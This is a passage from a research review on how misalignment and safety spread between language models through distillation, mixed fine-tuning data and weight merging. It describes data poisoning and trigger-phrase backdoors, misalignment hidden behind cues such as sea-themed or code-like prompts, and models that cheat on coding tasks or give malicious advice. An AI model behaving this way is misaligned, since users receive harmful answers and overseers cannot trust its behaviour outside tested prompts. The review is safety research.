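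Askin and colleagues suggest that alignment had the advantage because the models had received extensive safety training before the brief misaligning step. They also suggest that their 240 prompts may convey aligned behaviour better than misaligned behaviour. The experiment cannot separate the effect of safety training from that of the order of training, since each misaligned student was only one pass over 4,100 examples away from its aligned teacher. (Some researchers propose that fine-tuned models have a general tendency to spring back, which they call elasticity.)

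The weights could also move equally far in both directions without behaviour changing in proportion. Suppose each student moves 80% of the way to its teacher. The student of the misaligned teacher then has 80% of the misaligning change, and the student of the aligned teacher still has 20% of it. If 20% is too little to produce visibly bad answers, the second student looks fully aligned while the first looks only mostly misaligned. The judge's cut-off would add to this effect, because mildly bad answers count as aligned.

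König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, found a threshold of this sort in one of two models. They weakened a teacher's refusals by subtracting a steering vector from its activations, had it answer up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and trained a copy of the original model on the answers. They then gave both teacher and student 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test. At a moderate setting, the Llama-2 teacher gave unsafe answers to 45% of the requests and its student to only 5%, a position of 0.91. At the strongest setting, the figures were 97% and 33%, a position of 0.67. Qwen2.5 showed no such threshold, and its student's rate rose steadily from 12% to 60% as its teacher's rose from 23% to 92%. A threshold could therefore explain part of the asymmetry in some models. Measuring how far the weights moved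 in Askin's two runs would settle whether it does so there, but nobody has done this.

One result from Askin and colleagues points the other way, though it does not involve distillation. They trained a very small model on artificial token sequences in which "aligned" and "misaligned" were labels for two equally arbitrary ways of answering. Adding a single steering vector to the aligned model cut its aligned answers from 96% to 23%, while subtracting the vector from the misaligned model raised its aligned answers only from 55% to 64%. So later training is not always easier to undo than earlier training, and the method can change which direction looks easier.

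### The teacher sets the direction and the data set the amount

Under imitation, the teacher both writes the data and determines what the student should learn from them. With the other losses, one model can write the text while another supplies the probabilities. Askin and colleagues used this separation to investigate where a student's misalignment comes from.

One test used two Qwen models, one misaligned by bad medical tutoring and the other by bad summaries of sports texts. When the tutoring model was the teacher, its students had an average misalignment rate of 52.8% if it scored its own answers and 51.7% if it scored the summarising model's. When the summarising model was the teacher, the rates were 16.4% on its own answers and 12.8% on the tutoring model's. The pattern of misalignment across different kinds of prompt also followed the teacher that supplied the probabilities.

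The text could come from a different family of models. With a misaligned Qwen teacher and a Qwen student, the student's rate was 62.4% when Qwen wrote the text, 59.9% when OLMo wrote it and 58.9% when Llama wrote it. This is compatible with the earlier finding that a malicious Llama's number lists had almost no effect on a Qwen student, because Llama was the teacher in that experiment. In this one Llama only wrote the text, and the teacher and student still shared their starting weights.

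Changing the prompts had a much larger effect. The maths set contained more than six times as many answers as the open-ended set, and the answers were longer, yet the students trained on it moved less than half as far. This is probably because a maths solution has few places where a misaligned model would write something different from an aligned one. Even so, when the misaligned teacher supplied probabilities for the correct solutions that came with the maths dataset, its students still reached 21.8%, about three times the original model's rate.

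Checking the distillation text is therefore a weak safeguard for developers if the student also learns from the teacher's probabilities. It also means that the same harmless text can carry either alignment or misalignment, so the text alone gives neither trait an advantage.

### Refusals in ordinary distillation

Developers usually distil a skill from a capable and reasonably safe teacher, and rarely from a model that someone has deliberately made malicious. They hope the student will keep refusing harmful requests. Researchers test this differently from Askin, by giving the student harmful requests and counting how often it complies.

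A student model keeps most of its refusals when it is trained on its own answers. König and colleagues trained control students on harmless answers from the unaltered teacher, which was the same model as the students. Unsafe answers rose only from 1% to 2% for Llama-2 and from 4% to 6% for Qwen2.5.

They survive less well when a larger model teaches a smaller one. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three safety-trained students from larger safety-trained models of the same families, using a dataset of about 15,000 harmless instructions. Half of the loss trained the student to imitate the dataset's answers, and half trained it to match the teacher's probabilities. They ran each experiment in the usual chat format, with markers that separate the user's words from the model's, and again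 in plain text. As a control, they fine-tuned each student on the same answers without a teacher. For each student, the table shows the test on which compliance with harmful requests rose most.

| Student and test | Before | Distilled, chat format | Distilled, plain text | Fine-tuned without a teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 39.8% | 29.8% | 22.5% |
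| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 51.4% | 19.2% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 30.8% | 17.8% | 31.9% |

On other tests the changes were smaller, and a few went the other way. For Gemma and Qwen, fine-tuning without any teacher did as much damage as distillation, so the safe teacher neither caused nor prevented the damage. Budathoki and colleagues attribute it mainly to the student's format, but their figures only partly support this. When the Gemma student used the chat format and its teacher used plain text, compliance was 18.3%, compared with 51.4% when both used the chat format.

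Distilling step-by-step reasoning also makes models less safe. In *Slow Tuning and Low-Entropy Masking for Safe Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025) trained three small models on GPT-3.5's worked solutions to harmless reasoning problems, then tested them on 80 harmful requests from the AdvBench set. The share of safe responses fell from 55% to 16% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 48% to 28% for Llama-3.2-1B and from 71% to 45% for BLOOM-1.1B. The team prevented most of this decline without changing the teacher or adding safety data. They pulled the weights back towards their previous values after each pass, and left out of training the half of the reasoning tokens about which the student was most certain. With these changes, the shares of safe responses were 69%, 43% and 66%. The changes also lowered scores on the type of problem in the training data (36% instead of 65% for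 Qwen), although Qwen did slightly better on other reasoning tests.

The evidence from larger reasoning models is less clear. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from stronger reasoning teachers with matching ordinary chat models. On a set of adversarial prompts, the chat models had a safety score of 80% and the distilled models 20%. But a distilled model may refuse less because its teacher seldom refuses. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1, the teacher of a well-known series of distilled models, had no extensive safety training and answered a substantial portion of unsafe prompts harmfully. The size of the loss also depends on the test. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six of R1's students with their undistilled base models on Chinese-language prompts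 and found that two measures of refusal fell by only 1.3 and 4.9 points.

In the cleaner of these experiments, neither parent is misaligned. Both refuse most harmful requests and the student refuses fewer than either, so it does not lie between them and the common scale does not apply. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (Jahan and Sun, 2025) found the same pattern with a weaker teacher. After training on a medical model's harmless answers, the student complied with harmful medical requests more often than either the teacher or the model it started from. The student lost alignment, but misalignment did not spread to it from another model.

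### How refusals get lost in harmless data

Refusal appears only when a request is harmful, so a model that refuses dangerous requests can give the same answer to a harmless prompt as a model that accepts everything. If the training set contains only such prompts, the two models have the same loss, and training does not favor the one that refuses.

The shared-starting-point theorem leads to the same conclusion. The student's pull towards a trait depends on J(x)d, the amount by which the trait changes the teacher's output on the training inputs. On ordinary requests for advice, that amount is considerable for a tendency to give reckless advice and close to zero for a habit of refusing to help with bombs. The amount for the refusal habit need not be exactly zero, since a backdoor that responded to female names did pass weakly through number lists. The theorem does not predict any pull when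 the teacher is a larger model with different weights.

This explains why a student doesn't learn to refuse, but not why a student that already refuses would do so less often. Every example in a harmless dataset shows a model doing what the user asked. The student uses the same weights for harmful requests, so an update that makes it more likely to comply with harmless requests can also make it more likely to comply with harmful ones, and no term in the loss penalizes this. Budathoki and colleagues saw signs of this inside their students. After distillation in the chat format, the internal direction associated with refusal had shifted, and it separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less well. The damage should grow as the weights move further from their starting values. That would fit both the little damage seen in König's self-imitating students and the success of Ma's method, which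 limits how far the weights move.

Training on harmless data thus reduces the malicious answers that an emergently misaligned model gives to ordinary questions, but it can also make a safe model comply with more harmful requests. None of these studies ran the experiment needed to find out whether refusals also spread less easily than their absence. That would mean taking a student whose refusals had been removed, training it on a refusing teacher's harmless answers, and comparing the result with König's experiment.

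### Adding harmful requests to the data

The obvious remedy is to include harmful requests along with the teacher's refusals, but simply training students to imitate those refusals has had mixed results. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students that became less safe after training on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to harmful prompts in several languages, even though the teacher had failed on only 3.1% of such prompts. Many of the teacher's responses were careful attempts to be helpful without being harmful, and a student can copy their wording without the judgement behind it. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that students still gave harmful answers after training only on R1's safe responses. The reasoning in those responses often did not identify the request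 as harmful, went back and forth on whether to help, or included dangerous details before the refusal.

Text can still carry refusal habits, even between models with different starting weights. According to *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025), R1's Llama-based student sometimes settles whether to refuse in the first sentence of its reasoning, and the same patterns appear in R1's Qwen-based student. In *ThinkSafe* (2026), a student distilled from R1 improved by 14.3 points on a harmfulness measure after training on safety data that a Qwen model had written. When the Qwen model trained on safety data from the R1 student, it lost 22.6 points of reasoning performance.

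On-policy distillation looks more promising. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a teacher whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe explanations and refusals before pretraining. The students had the same size and architecture as the teacher but ordinary pretraining, and the prompts came from the teacher's safety texts. At first, all the students complied with under 3% of harmful requests, averaged over four tests. The researchers then fine-tuned each student on school maths, a kind of harmless training that tends to erode refusals.

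| Student's safety training | Compliance after maths training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training, no distillation | 14.2% |
| Distilled on the teacher's answers | 15.5% |
| Distilled on the student's own answers | 5.2% |
| The teacher itself | 0.8% |

With the undistilled student and the teacher as the two parents, the on-policy student's position is 0.67, and the position of the student that learned from the teacher's answers is slightly below 0. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the text on which the teacher gives its probabilities. A safe teacher rarely starts a harmful answer, so its answers do little to show the student how to turn away from one. The student does start such answers, and on-policy distillation corrects it at those points. The teacher's training also mattered. On-policy distillation from a teacher with only ordinary safety training left compliance at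 15.8%.

Both distilled students learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible tokens, so the relevant comparison is with full-distribution matching rather than plain imitation. In Askin's experiments, on-policy distillation and full-distribution matching spread about the same amount of misalignment. A related method, *SafeSteer* (2026), transferred safety from a teacher steered to refuse almost everything, and its students did not start refusing harmless requests. But Shang's student inherited only part of its teacher's robustness. When harmful examples made up 20% or more of the later training data, it was no safer than the student with ordinary safety training, while the teacher still complied with far fewer harmful requests than either student.

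## Mixing good and bad training data

When a developer mixes training data, the parents are sets of examples rather than the whole models used in distillation, and the developer may not know that one set is bad. Whether the good examples cancel out the bad ones depends less on their proportions than on whether the model can distinguish the two kinds and which kind comes last in training.

### How much bad data it takes

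In 2025, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples that mixed good and bad answers. Some datasets combined secure and insecure answers to coding tasks, and others combined correct and subtly wrong health advice. A judge then checked the models' answers to 44 prompts for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. Misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice was wrong. With code, it appeared only once 75% of the answers were insecure, and even then it was mild.

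All of the team's bad-advice datasets misaligned the model more than insecure code did, which the researchers attribute to how they generated the advice. A dataset with a weaker effect has to make up a larger share of the training data before the effect appears, so the gap between health advice and insecure code doesn't show that health is a more dangerous subject.

On this test, both series count against the dose claim. Training on only bad data made the model clearly misaligned, so if misalignment were proportional to the share of bad data, it should have been visible well below these thresholds. Instead, the good examples suppressed more misalignment than their share of the data would predict.

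Inside the model, however, a change was visible much earlier. Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to the words of morally dubious characters. It rose substantially after training on data with only 5% bad code or bad health advice, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. A stronger feature is not the same as harmful behaviour, but the bad examples had begun to change the model before the test detected anything. (The team proposes monitoring such features as an early warning.)

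The experiment can't separate the effect of the share of bad examples from the effect of their number, because the total stayed at 6,000. There were 300 bad examples at 5% and 4,500 at 75%. The thresholds also come from only one model and one amount of training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* reports that only 2 of 12 open models consistently became misaligned after training on insecure code. The misalignment appeared late in training, when the model had nearly finished learning the coding task, so a developer could avoid it by stopping at that point.

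### Bad data that the model can recognise

In Wang's code mixtures, nothing in a request indicated whether the answer would be secure or insecure. Dubiński and colleagues built datasets in which the bad examples had something in common. They generated recipes for 3,000 fish and seafood dishes, each with a dangerous ingredient or step (one recipe for baked cod included crushed oleander leaves), and normal recipes for 3,000 other dishes. They combined these into mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% dangerous recipes, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on them. To test the models, they wrote a sea-themed version of each of the eight open-ended questions common in this research.

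Trained with 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for a question about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for one about historical guests at a seafood dinner. The misaligned answers had nothing to do with recipes. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, said on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* that the model suggested stealing cargo from ships. The model did as well as the original GPT-4o on a standard truthfulness test that didn't mention the sea.

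GPT-4.1's behavior differed less sharply between the two kinds of prompt. The study's main text reports a misalignment rate of zero on plain questions for every mixture, but its appendix shows that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to several plain questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

Dubiński and colleagues then mixed bad and good data that had almost nothing in common. The bad data was the insecure code from the original study of emergent misalignment, and the good data was ordinary chat with answers written by GPT-4.1. They asked the eight questions both on their own and with a system prompt that told the model to fill in a template and format its answer as a Python string. The table gives the misalignment rates.

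| Insecure code in the mixture | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4o, code-like | GPT-4.1, plain | GPT-4.1, code-like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

On plain questions, the good data removed almost all misalignment, even when they made up only a tenth of the mixture. Under the code-like prompt, some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mixture. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern with insecure code and with bad security advice. For the security advice, the cue that brought out misalignment was a request to explain things as if to a complete beginner.

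Both results are lopsided on the common scale. In the original study, GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone gave misaligned answers to 20% of plain questions. If that model is the misaligned parent and the aligned parent's rate is 0%, the mixture with 90% insecure code has a position of at least 0.98, whereas a proportional effect would have put it at 0.1.

The 20% mixture falls on the misaligned side of neutral under this code-like prompt, even though there is no exact figure for the misaligned parent. If the model trained on insecure code alone had given only misaligned answers, the mixture's position would be 0.78, slightly below the neutral 0.8. Any lower rate for that parent would reduce the position further. In the original study, the rate was 65% when the prompts resembled code, which gives a position of 0.66.

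By the same rough estimate, the 90% mixture is at 0.62 under the code-like prompt, far above its neutral value of 0.1. So the dose claim holds for good chat data as well as insecure code, since a small share of either had a disproportionate effect, even on the test that suited the insecure code best.

These figures seem to conflict with Wang's, where 75% insecure code was enough to cause misalignment on ordinary prompts, probably because the good data differed. Wang's good examples were secure code, which doesn't train the model to answer open-ended questions well, while Dubiński's were chat, which is close to what the plain questions test. Differences between the judges may also contribute, though Wang's judge is stricter.

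### Why a mixture need not land in the middle

A short calculation shows why a recognisable cue matters so much. Suppose that a share w of the training answers to some type of prompt are bad, and the model gives a bad answer with probability p. Under plain imitation, the average loss is

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = w. If nothing distinguishes the prompts that have bad answers, training therefore pushes the model towards the proportional result, with 20% bad data leading to 20% bad answers.

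When a cue separates the bad examples from the good ones, the behaviour that minimises the loss no longer depends on w, the overall share of bad data. If all the fish recipes are poisoned and no others are, the loss is lowest when the model always poisons fish recipes and never poisons others. The share w affects only how often the model sees each kind of example, and so how quickly it learns each behaviour. With enough training, mixtures with 20% and 90% bad data would lead to the same two behaviours. GPT-4o's rates of 22.3% and 25.0% under the code-like prompt fit this prediction fairly well, and GPT-4.1's fit it less well.

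On this account, the model can match its aligned parent on one type of prompt and its misaligned parent on another, rather than averaging the two. A single figure for its position between them doesn't show this difference. Dubiński and colleagues offer a similar explanation, in which fine-tuning can lower the loss by shifting the model's behaviour in general or by tying the shift to a context. Good data reduce the general shift but may not necessarily remove the one tied to a context.

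The calculation covers only prompts like those in training, not unrelated ones such as a request for three philosophical thoughts from someone on a fishing boat. For other prompts, similarity to the bad data seems to matter. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) used the model's internal activity before the bad training to measure how far each test prompt was from the average training prompt. Across 12 settings, the trained models' answers were less evil on prompts further from the bad data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. In models without the bad training, the correlation was only −0.07. This suggests that misalignment declines gradually with distance from the bad data, and that no sharp boundary separates conditional misalignment, which appears on the closest prompts, from ordinary emergent misalignment.

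Askin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on bad answers for one kind of task misbehaved most on requests for the same kind of task. Whether the topic was medicine, finance or sport made less difference. Training on bad advice also led to a lot of bad tutoring, and vice versa, possibly because both allow direct instructions to the user.

More bad data does not always produce more misalignment on a given question. When Dubiński and colleagues offered GPT-4o one wish under the code-like prompt, the misalignment rate did not rise steadily with the share of insecure code. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the uncertainty ranges at the peak and the trough did not overlap. They do not explain the pattern.

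Bad data with a cue can also cause misalignment when it is very scarce and looks harmless. In an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues that Dubiński's team repeated, the training set held 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions (2.9% of the data) about personal matters, such as a favourite composer, with answers that fit Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for the same unusual answer format. When a prompt used that format, the resulting GPT-4.1 models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the test questions. They behaved normally when the prompt didn't use it.

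Some developers supply a cue on purpose. In inoculation prompting, they precede each bad example with an instruction that accounts for the behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it when people use the model. GPT-4.1 trained this way on insecure code behaved well without a system prompt, but was misaligned under harmless system prompts it had not seen in training, including one that called it a direct, honest assistant. The model had apparently learned a broader cue than the one the researchers supplied.

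Two changes to the training data weakened the link in a different dataset, which consists of deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's wrong answers, and 11.6% of the time after training on its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written-out reasoning lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

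A developer who knows nothing about the bad data is unlikely to guess the cue, and examining the model's internals may not help. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that training on a single subject shifts a model's activations even on random text, enough for an automated investigator to identify the subject. Mixing in unrelated data mostly removed this trace. Wang's toxic persona feature responded to diluted data, but in that experiment the good examples came from the same subject as the bad ones, and the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for. Nobody has shown that the feature would reveal a model that misbehaves only when someone mentions the sea.

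### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The strongest evidence that the share of bad data can be misleading comes from pretraining. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute planted malicious documents in the pretraining data of models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size, while 100 were not. Two co-authors, Davies and Gal (2025), note in a summary that the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's.

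The documents implanted a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish when a particular phrase, such as "sudo", appears in the prompt, according to Digital Watch's *Study warns that LLMs are vulnerable to minimal tampering*. Anthropic itself calls the backdoors simple and the behaviours low-stakes.

The model does not become misaligned in the sense meant here. It responds to one phrase with gibberish, which is not deceptive or malicious, and the finding doesn't cover how it treats people in general. The result therefore doesn't show how many documents it would take to give a large model bad values, or whether such values would spread beyond the trigger. Nobody ran the opposite test by planting 250 documents that tied a rare phrase to unusually good behaviour, and a harmless response to the phrase might be just as easy to implant.

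The cue calculation helps explain why the number of clean documents made so little difference. If clean documents almost never contain the trigger phrase, training on them won't teach the model to unlearn its response to that phrase, however many there are. Good answers to ordinary questions do directly train the model against emergent misalignment on those questions, which may be why 10% good chat data could suppress it while billions of clean tokens could not suppress the backdoor.

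### Good data after bad data

A developer who discovers that a model is misaligned can train it further on good examples. Wang and colleagues tried this on a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They trained it for 35 steps on secure code, with four examples per step. The paper gives the total as 120 examples, although these figures make 140. The misalignment rate fell to 0.1%, reflecting a single ambiguous answer. The same number of steps on correct health advice brought the rate to 0.5%.

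After about 180 steps, the model repaired with secure code wrote less insecure code than the one repaired with good health advice. The health advice had suppressed the broad misbehaviour but left more of the tendency to write insecure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds remained above GPT-4o's original level.

At face value, a little over a hundred good examples reversed the effect of 6,000 bad ones. This somewhat overstates the good data's advantage, because nobody looked for the smallest number of bad examples needed to misalign the model. The order of training also favoured the good data, since GPT-4o had behaved well until shortly before that training.

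Askin and colleagues compared the two directions more evenly. They took models misaligned by each of their 12 kinds of bad answers and fine-tuned them on good answers of each kind. Misalignment had spread unevenly and was strongest on the task in the bad data. But good answers of most kinds brought the misalignment rate close to zero, whichever kind of bad answer had caused the problem. In these models, narrow good data had a broader effect than narrow bad data. However, the team measured this as an average over its broad set of 240 prompts, which could hide misalignment that survives only on prompts close to the bad data.

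Dubiński and colleagues looked for such a remnant. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of good chat. After 10,000 examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions. With the code-like prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate on plain questions. It was 0% for a GPT-4o that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code. The misaligned answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. If they all came from those two, the average rate on them was about 1.6%.

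The remaining misalignment is small but unlikely to be chance. With 100 answers per question and three training runs, 0.41% is about ten answers at most. But GPT-4.1 also kept some misalignment under the code-like prompt, as did DeepSeek-V3.1 after about 43,000 good examples, and GPT-4o showed the same pattern with a different source of good data. Even on this test, the good data removed nearly all of the misalignment. The misaligned parent's rate was probably at least the 25.0% that GPT-4o reached with 90% insecure code, which puts the repaired model at 0.98 or above.

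The order of the training data mattered far more here than the proportion of bad data. The insecure-code dataset has 6,000 examples, so a model trained on it and then on 10,000 good examples saw 37.5% bad data overall. That is nearly twice the share in the 20% mixture, yet the model misbehaved only about one fiftieth as often under the code-like prompt. Good data that came last could overwrite the link between code and misbehaviour, while in a mixture each new batch of insecure code renewed it.

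The usual experiment on emergent misalignment uses the opposite order, with safety training first and bad data last, and there the bad data have more influence on answers to plain questions. In these runs, the most recent data consistently have more influence, whether they are good or bad. Based on their results, Wang and colleagues advise developers to take particular care over the data used near the end of training.

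More misalignment remained in a more realistic case. Dubiński and colleagues describe work at Anthropic by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues, who let models learn to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then gave them safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared in chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models worked as agents. Much as with the fish recipes, the bad behaviour survived in a setting the good data didn't cover, but here nobody had designed the cue.

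Better coverage may fix the remaining misalignment. In Askin's distillation runs, an aligned teacher lowered misalignment to near the original models' level, even on the kinds of prompts found in the bad data, so misalignment on those prompts doesn't have to stay high.

Early training data can still matter after later training has masked its effects. Askin and colleagues pretrained their small model on artificial sequences, varying the share of "misaligned" answers from 32.5% to 100%, and then trained it to give only "aligned" ones. When they later trained it on one narrow set of misaligned answers, misalignment on the hardest task spread to other subjects at a rate of 15% if all the pretraining answers had been misaligned, and about 7% if 32.5% had been. On the easiest task, the pretraining mixture made little difference. Since the two labels are arbitrary in this experiment, early exposure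 to good answers should help later good training in the same way.

### Good data in a model that was never aligned

All the repaired models had been through safety training before they were trained on bad data, so their recovery could be a return to that earlier state. A cleaner test is to take a model that has never had safety training, train it on good examples from one narrow subject, and check whether it improves on others. Researchers call this emergent alignment.

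Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*. They started from Mistral-7B, a pretrained model with no safety training, and fine-tuned it only to follow instructions. The resulting model gave unsafe answers more than 90% of the time on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples, half of them ordinary helpful answers and half good responses to a single type of harmful request, either harassment or illegal acts. To test the spread fairly, they removed harassment examples that also involved weapons and illegal-act examples that also involved misinformation.

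Every copy became much safer, both on the full test and on the types of request that the team had removed. Even in the worst case, the rate of harmful answers fell by about 56 percentage points. If an ideal aligned parent would score 0%, this drop corresponds to a position of around 0.6. As expected, copies that trained on all types of harmful request did even better.

Mistral-7B had no earlier safety training, so a return to safer past behavior cannot explain the change. But the model complied with harmful requests because it had never been taught to refuse them, not because it had been trained to be malicious. Teaching such a model to refuse may be easier than reforming one that gives harmful advice in response to innocent questions. HarmBench also counts only harmful answers, so a model that refused too often would score well.

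The good data taught the models more than a habit of refusing. Del Pinal and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers according to one of four sets of principles, based on consequentialism, duty-based ethics, virtue ethics or obedience to humans. They then asked each trained model whether it agreed with 360 statements about ethics. A model trained only on consequentialist responses to harassment or illegal requests agreed more with utilitarian statements than with duty-based ones. The obedience principles carried over less clearly.

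OpenAI found a similar spread in a large model that had already had some training. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations about health. They rewarded the model for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution in these conversations, and compared it with a model trained on standard data using the same computing power. The health-trained model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and its scores averaged 11.3 percentage points higher across all 19. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its score on a general misalignment test rose only from 84.0% to 87.7%, which could be due to chance.

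The improvement came from the reward. In a related run with conversations from many fields, the team rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions on the same conversations, and found no significant gain on any of ten representative tests. With the original reward, seven of the ten improved. Greater caution explains only part of the gain. The model refused 2.7% of everyday chats, up from 1.5%, but it also did better on questions that neither model refused.

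Training on harmless data can even make a model's behavior worse. A version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes suggested suicide to users unprompted, and it did so more often after Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on benign text written by people. Nothing in that text would teach the model to handle a vulnerable user well. By contrast, training on secure code or correct health advice was enough to repair emergent misalignment quickly.

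Small amounts of data can therefore spread good behaviour widely, as well as bad. Evans told Qureshi that he would expect roughly this symmetry, although companies want a very specific form of alignment and need it to be extremely reliable. No experiment has yet compared the two directions using the same model, equally narrow good and bad datasets, and a starting point midway between the parent models, so the symmetry remains a reasonable guess.

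Jagadeesh and colleagues also tested what happens when bad data follow good. They took a model that had been rewarded for beneficial traits and a version from before any reinforcement learning, and fine-tuned both on harmful medical advice. Both became much worse at medicine. On the general misalignment test, the earlier version lost 36 points and the model with the beneficial training lost 8. The good behaviour had become harder to undo, but the earlier version had also missed the standard reinforcement learning, so the result may be due as much to the length of training as to its content.

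## Averaging the weights of safe and unsafe models

Distillation and data mixing both involve training a model, while merging only requires arithmetic on the weights of finished models. An equal-weight average also counts both models equally, so merging should be the easiest way to find out whether misalignment has an advantage over alignment. In practice, the best-known merging results come from weights tuned for another purpose, so separating the effect of merging from the effect of tuning takes some work.

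### Task vectors and merging rules

Most merging methods start from a task vector, the difference between a specialist's weights θₜ and those of a base model θ₀:

τₜ = θₜ − θ₀

The merged model is the base plus a weighted sum of these differences:

θ = θ₀ + Σₜ λₜτₜ

If one weight is 0.50 in the base and 0.58 in the specialist, its entry in the task vector is 0.08, and λ = 0.25 gives a merged weight of 0.52. With a single specialist and λ between 0 and 1, the merged model is a weighted average of the base and the specialist. Merged weights can fall outside the range of the parents' weights when there are several specialists and their λs add up to more than 1.

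Three refinements are common. SLERP moves from one set of weights to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES drops the smallest entries of each task vector. Where some of the remaining entries would raise a weight and others would lower it, TIES keeps only those in the direction with the larger total. DARE drops entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

Song and Zheng give a bound on how much an equal average can lose. If K is the greatest curvature of the loss, then

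loss(average) − ½[loss(A) + loss(B)] ≤ (K ÷ 8) ‖θ_A − θ_B‖²

The bound applies to any smooth loss, including the loss on a set of refusals. The same reasoning limits how far the merged model's loss can fall below the midpoint of its parents' losses, so if the parents have similar weights, its loss must be close to that midpoint. This result favours neither the safe parent nor the unsafe one. But behaviour can still change unevenly, because a model that always picks its most probable next word will switch from refusing to complying as soon as "Sure" becomes more probable than "Sorry", however small the change in loss.

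### "One bad model spoils the bunch"

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) merged general chat models, which refuse most harmful requests, with specialist models that refuse far fewer. They gave each model 1,733 unsafe prompts from the BeaverTails-30K dataset and used the classifier Llama Guard 2 to measure the percentage of safe answers.

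One pair was the chat model Mistral (91.5% safe) and MAmmoTH, a science and maths specialist (64.8%). The other was Llama 3 (97.9%) and OpenBioLLM, a biomedical specialist (48.3%). The table gives each merged model's safety score and its position on a scale from the specialist's score (0) to the chat model's (1).

| Merging rule | Mistral + MAmmoTH | Position | Llama 3 + OpenBioLLM | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
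| TIES | 72.7% | 0.30 | 89.3% | 0.83 |
| DARE with TIES | 72.9% | 0.30 | 89.3% | 0.83 |
| SLERP | 75.1% | 0.39 | 82.3% | 0.69 |

The Mistral merges are closer to their unsafe parent and the Llama merges to their safe one, even though OpenBioLLM is the worse of the two specialists. These figures don't fully support the subtitle.

These tests also weren't fixed at equal weights. For TIES and DARE, the team tried λ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 with different amounts of pruning, and reported the merge that answered the most subject questions correctly. The neutral positions for those λ values in the weighted-sum formula are 0.75, 0.5 and 0, respectively. The tables don't list which λ value each reported merge used, so a position of 0.30 could be better or worse than neutral. In both pairs, the specialist was also the more accurate parent on its subject, so selecting for accuracy may have favored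 merges that weighted it heavily.

### Tuning a merge for skill alone

The more alarming results come from EvoMM, an evolutionary method that searches for merging weights automatically. It tries many sets of weights, scores the merged models on a task, and then tries new sets close to the best ones. Hammoud's team first ran it on subject questions and answers alone, then added unsafe questions paired with refusals. The models merged in this test were Mistral (91.6% safe), the maths specialist WizardMath (80.0%) and MAmmoTH (65.0%).

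| How the team set the weights | TIES | DARE with TIES |
|---|---|---|
| Grid search for accuracy | 76.5% | 72.8% |
| EvoMM with subject data only | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| EvoMM with subject and safety data | 76.6% | 81.1% |

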